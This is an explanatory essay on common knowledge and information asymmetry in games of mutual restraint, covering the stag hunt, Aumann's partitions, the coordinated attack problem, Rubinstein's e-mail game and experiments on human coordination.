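# Common knowledge and information asymmetry in coordination to avoid catastrophe

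## What common knowledge is, and why restraint can depend on it

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is a much stronger condition than everyone knowing the same thing. Philosophers and social scientists began to define it exactly in the late 1960s, and logicians and computer scientists took it up in the 1980s. Common knowledge matters for dangers that several actors can avoid only if each holds back, and where each will hold back only if sufficiently sure that the others will. Two states deciding whether to mobilise may be in this position, as may two firms rushing a hazardous technology to market. Both sides may want the safe outcome and still miss it because of what each does not know about the other.

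### The restraint game

A game with invented payoffs makes the problem exact. Two sides each choose whether to restrain themselves or press on with something dangerous, without seeing the other's choice. The table shows the payoffs for the side choosing the row.

| | Other side restrains | Other side presses on |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Press on | 3 | 2 |

The payoff of 2 when both sides press on already includes the risk of disaster. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. This game has two equilibria in which each side makes a definite choice: both restrain, since a side that switched alone would drop from 4 to 3, or both press on, since a side that held back alone would drop from 2 to 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only together.

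Let *p* be the probability that one side assigns to the other showing restraint. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and pressing on is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is at least as good as pressing on when 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, which gives a critical confidence of *p* = 2/3. If a side thinks the other is equally likely to show restraint or press on, restraint is worth 2 and pressing on is worth 2.5. Because pressing on does better at these even odds, mutual pressing on is the risk-dominant equilibrium, although both sides would be better off with mutual restraint.

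People who play such games for money do not always settle on the risk-dominant choice. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, had students at Brown University play sixteen stag hunts at once, over fifteen periods, with a new anonymous partner each period. In one of the sixteen, two cooperators earned 90 points each and two non-cooperators 60 each, while a lone cooperator earned 10 and the partner 65. Those payoffs give a critical confidence of 2/3, as in the restraint game. In that game, 44 percent of the students cooperated in the first period and only 10 percent in the fifteenth. But other students, who played a single stag hunt with a critical confidence of about 62 percent, cooperated more with experience and reached high rates, even though cooperation was still not risk-dominant. Dal Bó and colleagues also reanalysed eight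 earlier experiments. In some sessions where cooperation was not risk-dominant, nobody cooperated by the eighth period, and in others everyone did. Cooperation tended to be more common where the critical confidence was lower. The critical confidence therefore helps indicate how hard restraint will be, but a given group may settle on either cooperation or non-cooperation.

If the lone presser's payoff rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, pressing on is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2, which exceeds 4*p* for every probability from 0 to 1. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma. In a single play, no belief about the other side makes restraint the better choice, so better information does not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) analyses as a game an example of this problem that David Hume gave in 1740. Two farmers need each other's help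 at harvest, and their corn ripens at different times. The farmer with the later crop foresees that her neighbour, once she has helped him, will gain nothing by helping her. She therefore does not help him, he does not help her, and part of both crops rots. The farmers fail to cooperate because they understand each other perfectly well. Only a change in the payoffs, or the prospect of further dealings, would give either a reason to help.

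A single number can thus determine whether a rivalry is an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, and outsiders, including the rival, may be unable to observe that number.

### Mutual and common knowledge

Suppose the number is 3 for both sides, East and West, so that each prefers restraint if the other shows restraint. West will restrain itself only if it is at least two-thirds sure that East will too. East needs to be just as sure of West, so West has to judge what East expects West to do, which in turn depends on what East thinks West expects. Thomas Schelling illustrated this regress in 1960 with a couple who have lost each other in a department store, each trying to guess where the other will guess. Common knowledge that both sides will restrain themselves would end the regress, but the sides would need an agreement, a precedent or some other public ground for expecting restraint. Common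 knowledge of the payoffs is not enough, because both sides pressing on is still an equilibrium. Common *p*-belief, in which each level holds with probability at least *p* rather than with certainty, can be enough.

Private information is something that one actor knows and another does not. Mutual knowledge is weaker than common knowledge because everyone knows the fact, but they may not know that the others know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of students who all come to class knowing that the instructor will be late, though each may think she is the only one who knows. The fact becomes common knowledge once a student mentions it aloud.

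An endless series of conditions invites the objection that no finite mind could satisfy it. The philosopher David Lewis had an answer in *Convention* (1969), which contains the first full philosophical analysis of the idea. For Lewis, a fact is common knowledge in a group if there is some state of affairs that meets three conditions:

- everyone has reason to believe that the state of affairs holds;
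- it gives everyone reason to believe that everyone has reason to believe that it holds;
- it gives everyone reason to believe the fact in question.

The members must also share standards of reasoning and background information, and know that they share them. For example, an inspector might announce to delegations from East and West, gathered in one hall, that both sides have dismantled a certain weapon. The announcement is the state of affairs. Being in the hall gives West reason to believe that the announcement took place and that East has reason to believe this too. The announcement also gives West grounds to think the weapons are gone, so West can infer that East has the same grounds, and that East can infer the same about West. Each further level follows in the same way. Lewis required only that the reasons be available, so nobody has to work through every level. He later regretted the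 term "common knowledge" because what is common in this sense need not be knowledge, or even true. If the inspector is mistaken, both delegations still leave believing the finding and confident in each other.

Ordinary people seem to reason roughly this way. In two studies, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026, *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*) found that participants thought publicly witnessed events justified mutual understanding of any depth. But participants sometimes stretched the inference too far or confused who knew what.

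### Aumann's partitions

*Agreeing to Disagree*, by the game theorist Robert Aumann (1976), gives a definition of common knowledge that one can check mechanically. It divides the possible states of the world into cells, separately for each person. A person cannot tell apart the states within a cell, and knows a fact if it holds throughout the cell that contains the true state. To test whether a fact is common knowledge, one starts at the true state, moves to any state that is in the same cell for at least one person, and repeats the step from each new state. The fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state that one can reach this way.

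Aumann's own example has four equally likely abstract states, α, β, γ and δ. The following story fits his partitions of them. East has the assurance payoffs of the restraint game in α, β and γ, and those of the prisoner's dilemma in δ. West has reliable evidence of East's preferences in α and β, but none in γ and δ. α and β differ only in some detail that neither side observes. East knows its own preferences but does not know whether West has the evidence.

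| | Cells |
|---|---|
| West | {α, β} and {γ, δ} |
| East | {α, β, γ} and {δ} |

Suppose the true state is α, and it is common knowledge that West has the assurance payoffs. Both West and East know that East prefers mutual restraint, so this fact is mutual knowledge. But it is not common knowledge, because East cannot rule out γ, and in γ West could not rule out δ, where East would press on whatever West did.

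This gap is enough to endanger restraint. Without the evidence, West would think there was only a 1/2 chance that East had assurance payoffs, which is below 2/3, so it would press on. East cannot tell α, β and γ apart and gives γ a probability of 1/3. It can therefore be at most 2/3 sure of West's restraint, which is exactly the critical confidence. If β is slightly less likely than the other states, East's confidence falls below the threshold and East presses on. West has proof that East has assurance payoffs, but it can work out that East will press on, so it presses on too. Both press on even though both prefer mutual restraint and both know that both prefer it. If East had watched West receive the evidence, East could have ruled out γ, and at α the fact would have been common knowledge.

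### What a public announcement adds

The muddy children puzzle is the standard demonstration that a public statement can change behaviour without telling anyone a new fact. Its origin is obscure, but *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle* (van Ditmarsch, 2026) traces a possible ancestor to an 1823 footnote about a French parlour game in which players with blackened faces each think the others are laughing at someone else.

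In the modern version, *k* children in a group have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any child can tell that their own forehead is muddy. The children answer at the same time. They are truthful and reason perfectly, and this too is common knowledge. The muddy children answer no to the first *k* − 1 questions and yes to question *k*.

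If only one child is muddy, that child sees only clean faces and answers yes to the first question. If two are muddy, Alice and Bob, each sees one muddy face and answers no. Alice then reasons that if her own face were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes. He said no, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both answer yes to the second question. If three are muddy, each reasons that if its own face were clean, the other two would say yes to the second question. When they say no, each learns that it is muddy. All three then answer yes to the third question, and each additional muddy child adds one more round.

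When *k* is two or more, every child can already see that somebody is muddy. Yet *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) proves that without the father's statement the children would go on answering no for ever. Suppose Alice and Bob are the muddy children. Before the father speaks, both know that there is mud, but Alice thinks it possible that Bob sees none, so everyone knows there is mud but not everyone knows that everyone knows it. Without the announcement, Bob would say no even if he were the only muddy child, so Alice can learn nothing from his answer and the chain of inference never starts. In general, Halpern and Moses show that *k* muddy children begin with *k* − 1 levels of this knowledge and need *k*. The father's public announcement supplies every level at once, whereas telling each child privately, without the others noticing, would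 achieve nothing.

*Common knowledge revisited* points out that the puzzle needs only finitely many levels, so the puzzle does not strictly prove that anyone needs common knowledge. It does show that what people do can depend on the number of levels, and that a public statement is an easy way to create as many as are needed.

Real people, who are not perfect logicians, also respond to how they are told something. In an experiment described in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014), participants could attempt a risky joint venture with a partner. Some learned the payoffs privately, some through a messenger who informed both partners (shared knowledge), and some over a loudspeaker (common knowledge). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, about 10 percent took the risk with private knowledge, just under half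 with shared knowledge, and about 90 percent with common knowledge. The effect was large, but the partners were in a make-believe hot dog trade and had nothing to fear from each other beyond wasted effort. Rivals who suspect each other's motives may well react less strongly.

### Four things an actor may not know

The facts that must become common knowledge depend on which facts are hidden. An actor may not know the other side's aims, its strength or progress, its actions, or the size of the danger, and each of these affects a different part of the restraint game.

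A side's payoff from pressing on alone is 3 or 5, depending on its aims. The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a model of mistrust between states on this distinction, and Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested the model experimentally in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. In the model, benign states have assurance preferences and hostile states have prisoner's dilemma preferences. Each state knows its own type, meaning the private facts that determine what it wants or can do, and its "trust" is the probability it assigns to the other state being benign. In the restraint game, a hostile side always presses on, so a benign side needs trust of at least 2/3 to restrain itself, even if a benign counterpart would always do the same.

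Beliefs about the other player's trust also matter, even when the payoffs are the same for everyone, and being open about mistrust does not help coordination. In *Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game*, researchers labelled participants as high or low trusters based on a questionnaire. In the sessions where both players knew both labels, pairs of high trusters cooperated 61 percent of the time and pairs of low trusters 22 percent.

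Strength and progress change what a side stands to win or lose. If East may be close to a decisive lead, West could lose more by holding back alone. If West's payoff for doing so falls from 0 to −1, the critical confidence rises from 2/3 to 3/4. A side that is privately sure of winning if it presses on alone may have a payoff of 5 for doing so when its rival thinks it is 3, so hidden strength can turn one game into the other without malice.

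A side chooses its actions, unlike its type. Suppose East could see West's choice before making its own. In the assurance game, West could then restrain itself safely, because East would prefer a payoff of 4 to one of 3 and restrain itself too. In the prisoner's dilemma, East would take advantage of West's restraint to get 5. Verification, by which one actor checks another's conduct without relying on its word, therefore solves the problem in a single assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, it helps only if cheating would also bring a penalty or put future gains at risk.

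The figure of 2 already takes the size of the danger into account. For simplicity, suppose disaster is possible only when both sides press on, and that their both pressing on is worth 3 without a disaster and −7 with one. A 10 percent chance of disaster then gives an expected value of 2, the original figure.

| Chance of disaster if both press on | Payoff of mutual pressing on | Critical confidence |
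|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 3/4 |
| 10% | 2 | 2/3 |
| 20% | 1 | 1/2 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 |

A side that perceives more danger needs less assurance about its rival before restraint becomes the better choice. If it puts the danger at 30 percent, restraint is never the worse choice. A side that underrates the danger will demand more assurance than one that sees it correctly, and its rival may not know which of the two it faces.

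### Asymmetric information and shared uncertainty

Each side normally knows its own aims, strength and conduct better than its rival does. This is an information asymmetry, meaning that the actors hold different private information that matters to their choices. Ignorance about the danger can instead be shared, if nobody knows how likely disaster is and everybody knows that nobody does.

Shared uncertainty need not make restraint harder. Suppose it is common knowledge that both sides think the chance of disaster is equally likely to be zero or 20 percent. The average is 10 percent, so if they care only about average payoffs, the payoff when both press on is still 2 and the critical confidence is still 2/3, as if they were certain the chance was 10 percent. If each side instead has a private estimate, it must also guess the other's, and a public signal may then have more influence in a crisis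 than its accuracy alone would justify.

An example from Aumann shows the difference between information asymmetry and uncertainty. Two people know nothing about a coin's bias, and each gets one private toss. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3; the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, both can work out that the coin landed heads once and tails once, and both move to 1/2. They now have the same information, but two tosses still leave them uncertain about the coin's bias.

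Aumann proved the general result that people who start from the same prior probabilities must hold the same revised probability for an event if their revised probabilities are common knowledge. It is not enough for them to know each other's figures. One exchange of figures may not bring them to agreement either, because a person who hears only the figure cannot tell how much evidence lies behind it. Someone who has seen three heads in four tosses also arrives at 2/3, and someone who has seen one head in four at 1/3. Two governments that trade only their estimates of a risk have the same problem, and would have to keep revising and reporting those estimates until they matched.

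All of this depends on the assumption of a common prior, which philosophers and economists dispute. Aumann granted that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly about probabilities, and thought they might suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning. If such suspicion causes a disagreement about danger, releasing more data may not narrow it.

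## Why repeated confirmation does not produce common knowledge

An inspector who addresses both delegations in one hall creates common knowledge immediately. Rivals are more often apart and have to rely on messages that may not arrive. Acknowledging each message, then acknowledging the acknowledgement, and so on, reassures both sides less than one would expect. Under some conditions, a long exchange of confirmations leaves them less willing to act together than a single message would have.

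### The coordinated attack problem

The computer scientist Jim Gray published the standard version of the problem in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will be destroyed. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger. Neither general will attack unless certain that the other will too. Attacking here is like restraint in the restraint game, because it benefits a side only if the other side does the same.

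Suppose the first general sends the message "attack at dawn" and it arrives. The second general now knows the plan, but the first does not know that the message arrived and so may hold back. The second general therefore sends an acknowledgement. If it arrives, the first general knows that the second knows the plan. But the second general cannot tell whether the acknowledgement arrived, and if it did not, the first general still lacks confirmation and will stay on the hill. The first general could send another messenger to confirm receiving the acknowledgement, but would not know whether that messenger got through.

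Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge about knowledge. A finite number of levels was enough in the muddy children puzzle. Halpern and Moses point out that common knowledge would be enough for the coordinated attack, but that no finite number of levels is.

*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) gives a short proof that no number of delivered messages can make the attack safe. Suppose some number did, and let *n* be the smallest such number. The sender of message *n* does not know whether it arrived. If it did not, only *n* − 1 messages got through, which is too few by assumption. The sender therefore holds back, so *n* messages do not make the attack safe either, which contradicts the assumption.

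Aumann's test gives the same result. If ten messages have arrived, the sender of the tenth cannot tell whether ten or only nine arrived. If only nine arrived, the sender of the ninth cannot rule out that only eight did. The same reasoning continues down to the state in which no message has arrived, where the second general cannot tell whether the first has a plan. Because this chain leads to a state in which the first general has no plan, the plan is not common knowledge. An eleventh message would add a step to the chain without changing the result.

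Halpern and Moses prove the general result that no exchange of messages can create common knowledge when communication is not guaranteed. They also show that when a group acts simultaneously, the action becomes common knowledge. A group that cannot attain common knowledge therefore cannot guarantee simultaneous action either.

The generals, however, insist on certainty. A real commander might send a hundred messengers with the same order and then attack, accepting a very small risk that the enemy had caught them all. The proof does not show whether confirmations help people who need only be confident enough to act.

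### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) took up that question with players who weigh payoffs and probabilities instead of demanding certainty. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's retelling, Lizzi and Joanna want to have dinner together at whichever branch of a restaurant their favourite chef is working in that day. He is at branch A with probability 0.51 and at branch B with probability 0.49. B is the risky choice because anyone who sits there alone has to pay an exorbitant parking fee.

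| | Chef at A | Chef at B |
|---|---|---|
| Both go to A | 2 each | 0 each |
| Both go to B | 0 each | 2 each |
| One goes to each branch | 0 at A, −4 at B | 0 at A, −4 at B |

Only Lizzi learns where the chef is. If the women cannot communicate, their best strategy is to always go to A, which gives each of them 1.02 on average. If his location were common knowledge, they could both go to him and get 2 each. A telephone call would make it common knowledge, but they have only e-mail. They agree that Lizzi will send Joanna a message if and only if the chef is at B. Their computers automatically reply to every message they receive, including replies. The system loses each message with a small probability *e*, and the exchange stops at the first loss.

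Suppose the chef is at B and one of the women thinks the other will go there with probability *p*. Going to B is worth 2*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 4, and going to A is worth 0. B is the better choice when *p* is above 2/3, so the critical confidence is the same as in the restraint game.

Rubinstein's result holds for any equilibrium in which Lizzi goes to A when the chef is at A. In that case, going to A is always at least as good for her as the alternative. The proof covers each possible length of the exchange in turn, starting with the shortest.

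1. Joanna has received nothing. Either the chef is at A, which had probability 0.51, or he is at B and the first message got lost, which had probability 0.49*e*. It is therefore more likely than not that he is at A and that Lizzi is going there. Going to A is worth at least 1 to Joanna on average, and going to B at best −1, so she goes to A.
2. Lizzi has sent one message and heard nothing. Either her message got lost, with probability *e*, or it arrived and the reply got lost, with probability (1 − *e*)*e*. The chance that her own message was the one that got lost is *e* / [*e* + (1 − *e*)*e*], which simplifies to 1/(2 − *e*). This is more than one half. If her message did get lost, Joanna has received nothing and goes to A. Lizzi is thus less than 1/2 sure that Joanna will go to B, when she needs to be 2/3 sure, and so she goes to A.
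3. Joanna has received Lizzi's message, has replied and has heard nothing more. By the same calculation, her reply got lost with probability 1/(2 − *e*). In that case Lizzi has sent one message without an answer, and goes to A. Joanna therefore goes to A too.

The reasoning in the third step applies to every longer exchange, with the names changed. Even after a thousand confirmations, neither woman goes to B, just as neither would have without e-mail, although both know that the chef is there and each knows a great deal about what the other knows.

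A more reliable e-mail system makes no difference. The exchange will probably last longer, but it always stops somewhere, and whoever is then waiting for an answer knows that either her own last message or the reply to it was lost. Her own message is slightly more likely to be the one lost, because the reply can get lost only if her message arrived first. If the system loses one message in a hundred, the chance that hers was lost is about 0.503, and if it loses one in a million, the chance is still just above one half.

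Rubinstein himself found this hard to reconcile with what people would do. He thought that if a player's computer had sent 17 messages, most of us would expect her to go to B. But *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on variations of the game, finds that the result still holds when the timing of messages is more realistic. It also holds when more players are added, if they meet publicly but never all at once.

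The paradox depends on the payoffs. A player whose last message went unanswered still believes with probability (1 − *e*)/(2 − *e*), just under one half, that it arrived. If the critical confidence were lower than that, Lizzi would go to B at the second step and the chain of reasoning would break. In the restraint game, a greater danger would have this effect. If the chance of disaster when both sides press on rises from 10 to 25 percent, the critical confidence falls from 2/3 to 1/3. The paradox therefore affects rivals for whom mutual restraint is the best outcome but restraint is not risk-dominant.

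### Common *p*-belief and what it rescues

The game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a condition weaker than common knowledge in 1989. A person *p*-believes a fact if they assign it a probability of at least *p*, given everything they have observed. The fact is common *p*-belief if everyone *p*-believes it, everyone *p*-believes that everyone *p*-believes it, and so on without end.

The doubts allowed at each level need not multiply, so 0.9 at the first level need not become 0.81 at the second and keep shrinking toward zero. An example with a single message shows why. Suppose East and West are both preparing for war because of a report that a third power is about to attack. Only West can find out whether the report is false, and both think it is at least as likely to be true as false. If it is true, both do better to keep preparing. If it is false, they are in the restraint game.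 West sends one message if the report is false, the line loses one message in ten, and East sends no confirmation.

If the message arrives, East is certain of it and West is 0.9 sure, so both sides believe with probability at least 0.9 that it has arrived. Anyone who is at least 0.9 sure that it arrived is therefore at least 0.9 sure that both sides are at least 0.9 sure of it, and the same reasoning gives every further level. The confidence does not shrink from one level to the next, because each level depends on the same event, the message's arrival. It is now common 0.9-belief that the report is false. In general, one message that gets lost with probability *e* creates common (1 − *e*)-belief if it arrives.

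This is enough for restraint. Suppose East plans to hold back if it receives the message and to press on if it does not. After sending the message, West is 0.9 sure that East will hold back, so restraint is worth 4 × 0.9, or 3.6, to West, and pressing on is worth 2.9. If East receives the message, it knows that West is holding back, and it prefers 4 to 3. The plan works for both sides as long as 1 − *e* is at least 2/3, so the line can lose up to a third of messages.

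If automatic confirmations could continue without limit, mutual restraint would fail. With the same line, a side waiting for an answer puts the chance that its last message got lost at 1/1.9, or about 0.53, so it is only 0.47 sure that the other side will hold back. At that level of confidence, restraint has an expected value of 1.89 and pressing on has one of 2.47, so the side does better by pressing on.

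Confirmations also fail to produce common *p*-belief for any *p* of one half or more. Suppose they did produce it, and take the shortest exchange after which it formed. One side is still waiting for the last message, which was lost. That side cannot tell this exchange from one that ended a message earlier, and it thinks the earlier ending more likely. The common belief has not formed in the shorter exchange, so that side puts the chance that it has formed below one half, but common *p*-belief would require it to be at least *p* sure. A thousand confirmed messages therefore cannot give the two sides common 0.5-belief, even though one unconfirmed message can give them common 0.9-belief.

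A side that expects no answer learns nothing when none arrives. With automatic confirmation, however, every exchange ends in silence, and that silence proves that a message was lost.

Confirmation does less damage if both sides know in advance when it will stop. Suppose East confirms West's message once and West sends nothing more. East restrains itself if it receives the message, because it is 90% sure that its confirmation arrived. West restrains itself only if it receives the confirmation. The table compares the results when the report is false and the line loses one message in ten.

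| Scheme | Both restrain | One side restrains alone |
|---|---|---|
| One message, no confirmation | 90% | 10% (West) |
| One message, one confirmation | 81% | 9% (East) |
| Automatic confirmation without end | 0% | 0% |

Even the single confirmation makes joint restraint less likely, because two messages must get through instead of one. If West wants more assurance, it does better to send the same message again. If losses were independent, three copies would all be lost only once in a thousand times, though a jammed line would block all three.

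A mediator can also help. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) changes Rubinstein's game so that a mediator informs both players. The players can then coordinate on the risky action with only mutual knowledge, provided that the chance of a lost message is below a limit set by the payoffs. If the mediator writes to each side separately and each message is lost independently with probability *e*, a side that has received the news assigns probability 1 − *e* to the other having received it too. In the restraint game, the limit on *e* is again one third.

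Monderer and Samet found a further difference between judging a plan in advance and judging it at the moment of action. Suppose Lizzi and Joanna, with their automatic replies back on, agree that each will go to B whenever she knows that the chef is there, and that the system loses one message in a hundred. Before the day begins, Lizzi can expect to gain only about 0.01 by planning to break the agreement if she gets no reply, since she will very probably get one. But if she sends a message and gets no reply, she expects to gain about 1 by going to A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the general result that, with common *p*-belief at a high enough *p*, the players have a plan that looks nearly optimal beforehand. Once they have their private information, it still looks nearly optimal if the system has no replies, but not if it has them. Two governments could therefore sincerely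 agree on a procedure in quiet times and find, in the one crisis where a line failed, that neither wanted to follow it.

### How people behave

Bolander and colleagues tested how far people follow this kind of reasoning. They thought long chains of messages would confuse participants, so they built the uncertainty into the starting position of a game about two coworkers and a cup of coffee.

The colleagues arrive at work by bus between 8:10 and 9:10, always ten minutes apart. Each knows only their own arrival time and has to choose between the canteen and the office. If both arrive before 9:00, meeting in the canteen is best. Otherwise, both should go to their offices. Ending up in different places is the worst result, and meeting in the canteen when either arrived at 9:00 or later is just as bad.

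Someone who arrives at 8:50 has time for coffee, but the colleague may be arriving at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both have time, but the colleague may be arriving at 8:50 and be unsure of that. Someone who arrives at 8:30 knows that both know they have time. Each earlier bus adds another level of knowledge, but no arrival time is early enough for common knowledge. Suppose both go to the office if they arrive at 9:00 or later, as they should. If either goes to the canteen after arriving at any earlier time, then for some pair of arrival times they will end up in different places. They can rule this out only if both always go to the office.

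In the main experiment, 680 people recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks played up to ten rounds in pairs. Each player began with a $10 bonus and after each round stated how certain they were that they had matched their colleague's choice. A very certain player lost about one cent if both went to the canteen, two cents if both went to the office, and $9.21 if their choices differed. If both had always gone to the office, each would have finished with $9.80. In two further experiments, 122 students at the Technical University of Denmark played up to 30 rounds, knowing they would not be paid.

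Hardly anyone followed the safe plan. The online participants kept $2.36 of their bonus on average, more than half of them lost all of it, and only 46 of the 340 pairs finished ten rounds with any left. Across the three experiments, players went to the canteen about 90 percent of the time when they arrived at 8:40 and about half the time when they arrived at 8:50. When one player arrived at 8:50, nearly half the pairs ended up in different places. Experience made little difference. The students did somewhat better. Those on a course about multi-agent systems, who had already studied social cognition, did best, but they did not settle on the safe plan either.

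After the game, the researchers asked participants what time the colleagues could have agreed on in advance as safe for going to the canteen. About three quarters named a time from 8:30 to 8:50, and fewer than 4 percent correctly answered that there is no such time. When asked about an arrival at 8:10, 89 percent said it would be common knowledge that both had come before 9:00, though some may have meant the phrase in its everyday sense. Bolander and colleagues conclude that people mistake a few levels of shared knowledge for common knowledge and take costly risks as a result.

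The losses are real, but the payoffs weaken the comparison with a security crisis. In the e-mail game, a worried player can go to A and be sure of losing nothing. The canteen game has no such safe option, because a player who goes to the office while the colleague waits in the canteen also gets the full penalty. For a very certain player, the critical confidence for the canteen was about one half. Given how other people played, someone who arrived at 8:20 and went to the office would usually have lost the bonus. Many participants may have seen the logic and rightly doubted that their partner would act on it. The experiment is better evidence that people do not expect each other to reason through many levels than that they are unable to reason that way.

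In the hot dog experiment of Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker (2014), far more people attempted the risky venture after a loudspeaker announcement than with private or shared knowledge. Bolander and colleagues note that these attempts did not vary with the payoffs, though they should have if people were comparing their confidence with a threshold. They also say that people in some studies of this type struggled to tell one depth of shared knowledge from another. People evidently respond to an announcement that everyone hears. Without one, they seem to have a rough sense that the other person knows, and may barely distinguish two levels of shared knowledge from five.

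### Whether people need common knowledge

People do meet for dinner after exchanging two or three messages, and armies do coordinate attacks by radio. The philosopher Harvey Lederman therefore argued in 2018 that the two puzzles stem less from communication than from an assumption hidden in the models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepts that if the generals have common knowledge that they are rational, they will attack only if they also have common knowledge that they will attack. But he thinks common knowledge of rationality is a convenient simplification that is generally false of real people. Without that assumption, the generals can attack, and the players of the e-mail game can go to B after finitely many messages.

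We can use the dinner story to work out how much doubt this takes. Suppose the system loses one message in a hundred, and Joanna thinks Lizzi may be a person who goes wherever she knows the chef to be. Joanna has received one message, has replied, and hears nothing. If her reply arrived, Lizzi will go to B. If it did not, a calculating Lizzi will go to A, but the simple one will still go to B. If Joanna thinks there is slightly more than a one-third chance that Lizzi is the simple kind, she is 2/3 confident that Lizzi will go to B, so she goes there after receiving only one message. A calculating Lizzi can foresee this and goes to B as soon as she has a reply, so the chain of reasoning stops at its second step. A reputation for not overthinking things can therefore be an asset in a game like this. But one-third is a lot of doubt, and rivals who suspect each other of cold calculation may have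 less.

Others explain the success of ordinary exchanges differently. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson showed in 2001 that if sending messages or attending to them lowers players' payoffs, long streams of confirmation do not occur or the players ignore them. Cédric Paternotte argued in 2017 that what people ordinarily call common knowledge is a probabilistic common belief, which a limited number of exchanges can produce. On his account, this belief becomes more fragile as more people have to share it, which would matter more for an agreement among twenty states than for one between two. Richmond Thomason objected in 2021 to Lederman's appeal to a commonsense notion of rationality, and thought the answer lay in how people actually deliberate and come to share attitudes.

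### Whether people can have it

Lederman argues, more radically, that nobody ever has common knowledge of anything. Suppose Alice and Bob are looking at a toy sailboat whose mast is 300 centimetres tall, and both can plainly see that the mast is taller than 100 centimetres. Because eyesight is inexact, for all Alice knows, the mast looks 299 centimetres tall to Bob. If it did, then for all Bob would know, it would look 298 centimetres tall to Alice. Two hundred such steps lead to a mast of 100 centimetres, so it is not common knowledge that the mast is taller than that. These steps have the same form as those from ten delivered messages down to none. Lederman extends the argument to every source of public information, and concludes that coordination cannot depend on common knowledge, since people coordinate all the time.

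Appealing to probabilities instead does not obviously help, because the sailboat argument can be restated for common belief and for probabilistic common belief, as Sbardolini (2024) points out in *Who's afraid of common knowledge?*. Daniel Immerman's 2021 reply to the sailboat argument was that its steps often fail because people can rule out the values in between. If Alice and Bob knew that thieves had taken every mast between 100 and 300 centimetres, the argument could not proceed through those heights. A short written message may leave a similar gap, since no other message is only minutely different from "the report is false". Inexact signals, such as troop movements seen from a distance, leave no such gap.

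Sbardolini thinks that Immerman's reply does not answer another argument, which starts from the fact that people disagree in public. If public information always became common knowledge, then by Aumann's theorem two rational people with the same prior probabilities could not disagree openly, however different their evidence had been. Denying that they share a prior avoids this conclusion but does not resolve the sailboat case. Sbardolini sees no single reply that deals with every version of the problem.

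His own solution is to accept that ordinary people lack common knowledge but keep the theories that assume it. He says these theories describe ideally rational people, who are not ignorant of each other's minds in the way we are. The theories help us understand what collective rationality is, but they do not predict how we will behave. If he is right, the e-mail game does not predict what two governments will do with an unreliable communication line, and the results from the canteen game are not surprising.

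Even then, public announcements could still be useful. Lederman distinguishes public information, which is open to everyone involved, from common knowledge, which has infinitely many levels. On the usual theory, the loudspeaker in the hot dog experiment supplied both, but on Lederman's it supplied only public information. Either way, the announcement made people much more willing to take the risk. Someone trying to avert a disaster needs to know what makes rivals confident enough to hold back, but does not need to settle whether the resulting state of mind has infinitely many levels.

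### A definition that allows for delay

Even when a message is certain to arrive, uncertainty about its delivery time can prevent common knowledge. Suppose a message takes either one second or two, and the receiver does not know when it was sent. After two seconds, the sender knows that it has arrived. But if it took two seconds, the receiver has only just got it and thinks it may have taken one, in which case the sender would not yet be sure of its arrival. The sender must wait another second to be sure that the receiver knows that the sender knows. Each further level takes more time, so no finite wait is long enough for all of them. Halpern and Moses had found that, under the standard definition, a fact becomes common knowledge only if everyone comes to know it at the same instant, and Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, trace the difficulty to this requirement.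 Taken strictly, it would prevent anything said in an online meeting, or even a deal sealed with a handshake, from becoming common knowledge, because the participants come to know it at slightly different times.

Gonczarowski and Moses define common knowledge in terms of events instead of a shared instant. Under this definition, the content of a message is common knowledge if the sender, *as she sends it*, knows that the receiver, *as he receives it*, knows that the sender, *as she sent it*, knew it, and so on. The two events may be hours apart, as long as one never happens without the other. A note that a pigeon takes between seven and eight hours to deliver meets this definition if pigeons always arrive. Where nobody's knowledge changes over time, the new definition agrees with the old one, and a version of Aumann's theorem on disagreement still holds under it.

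In their example, two generals want to attack at sundown but have no accurate clocks. Each must start preparing at least an hour before sundown. Around noon, one of them learns whether conditions will be right and sends the news by an emissary, who is certain to arrive but may take one to two hours. Common knowledge in the old sense does not arise before sundown, so generals who waited for it would miss their chance. Common knowledge in the new sense does arise in time, so the first general can start preparing when she sends the emissary, and the second when the emissary arrives.

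The new definition does not solve the coordination problem in the e-mail game, and Gonczarowski and Moses do not claim that it does. Their generals succeed because the emissary is sure to get through. But they note that if the loss from acting alone is finite, one can relax common *p*-belief in the same way. West's single message about the false report would then be enough even over a line that was slow as well as unreliable. When West sends it, West is 0.9 sure that East will receive it, and when East receives it, East knows that West is holding back. Neither needs to know how long the message took, provided that any message that arrives does so before East has to choose.

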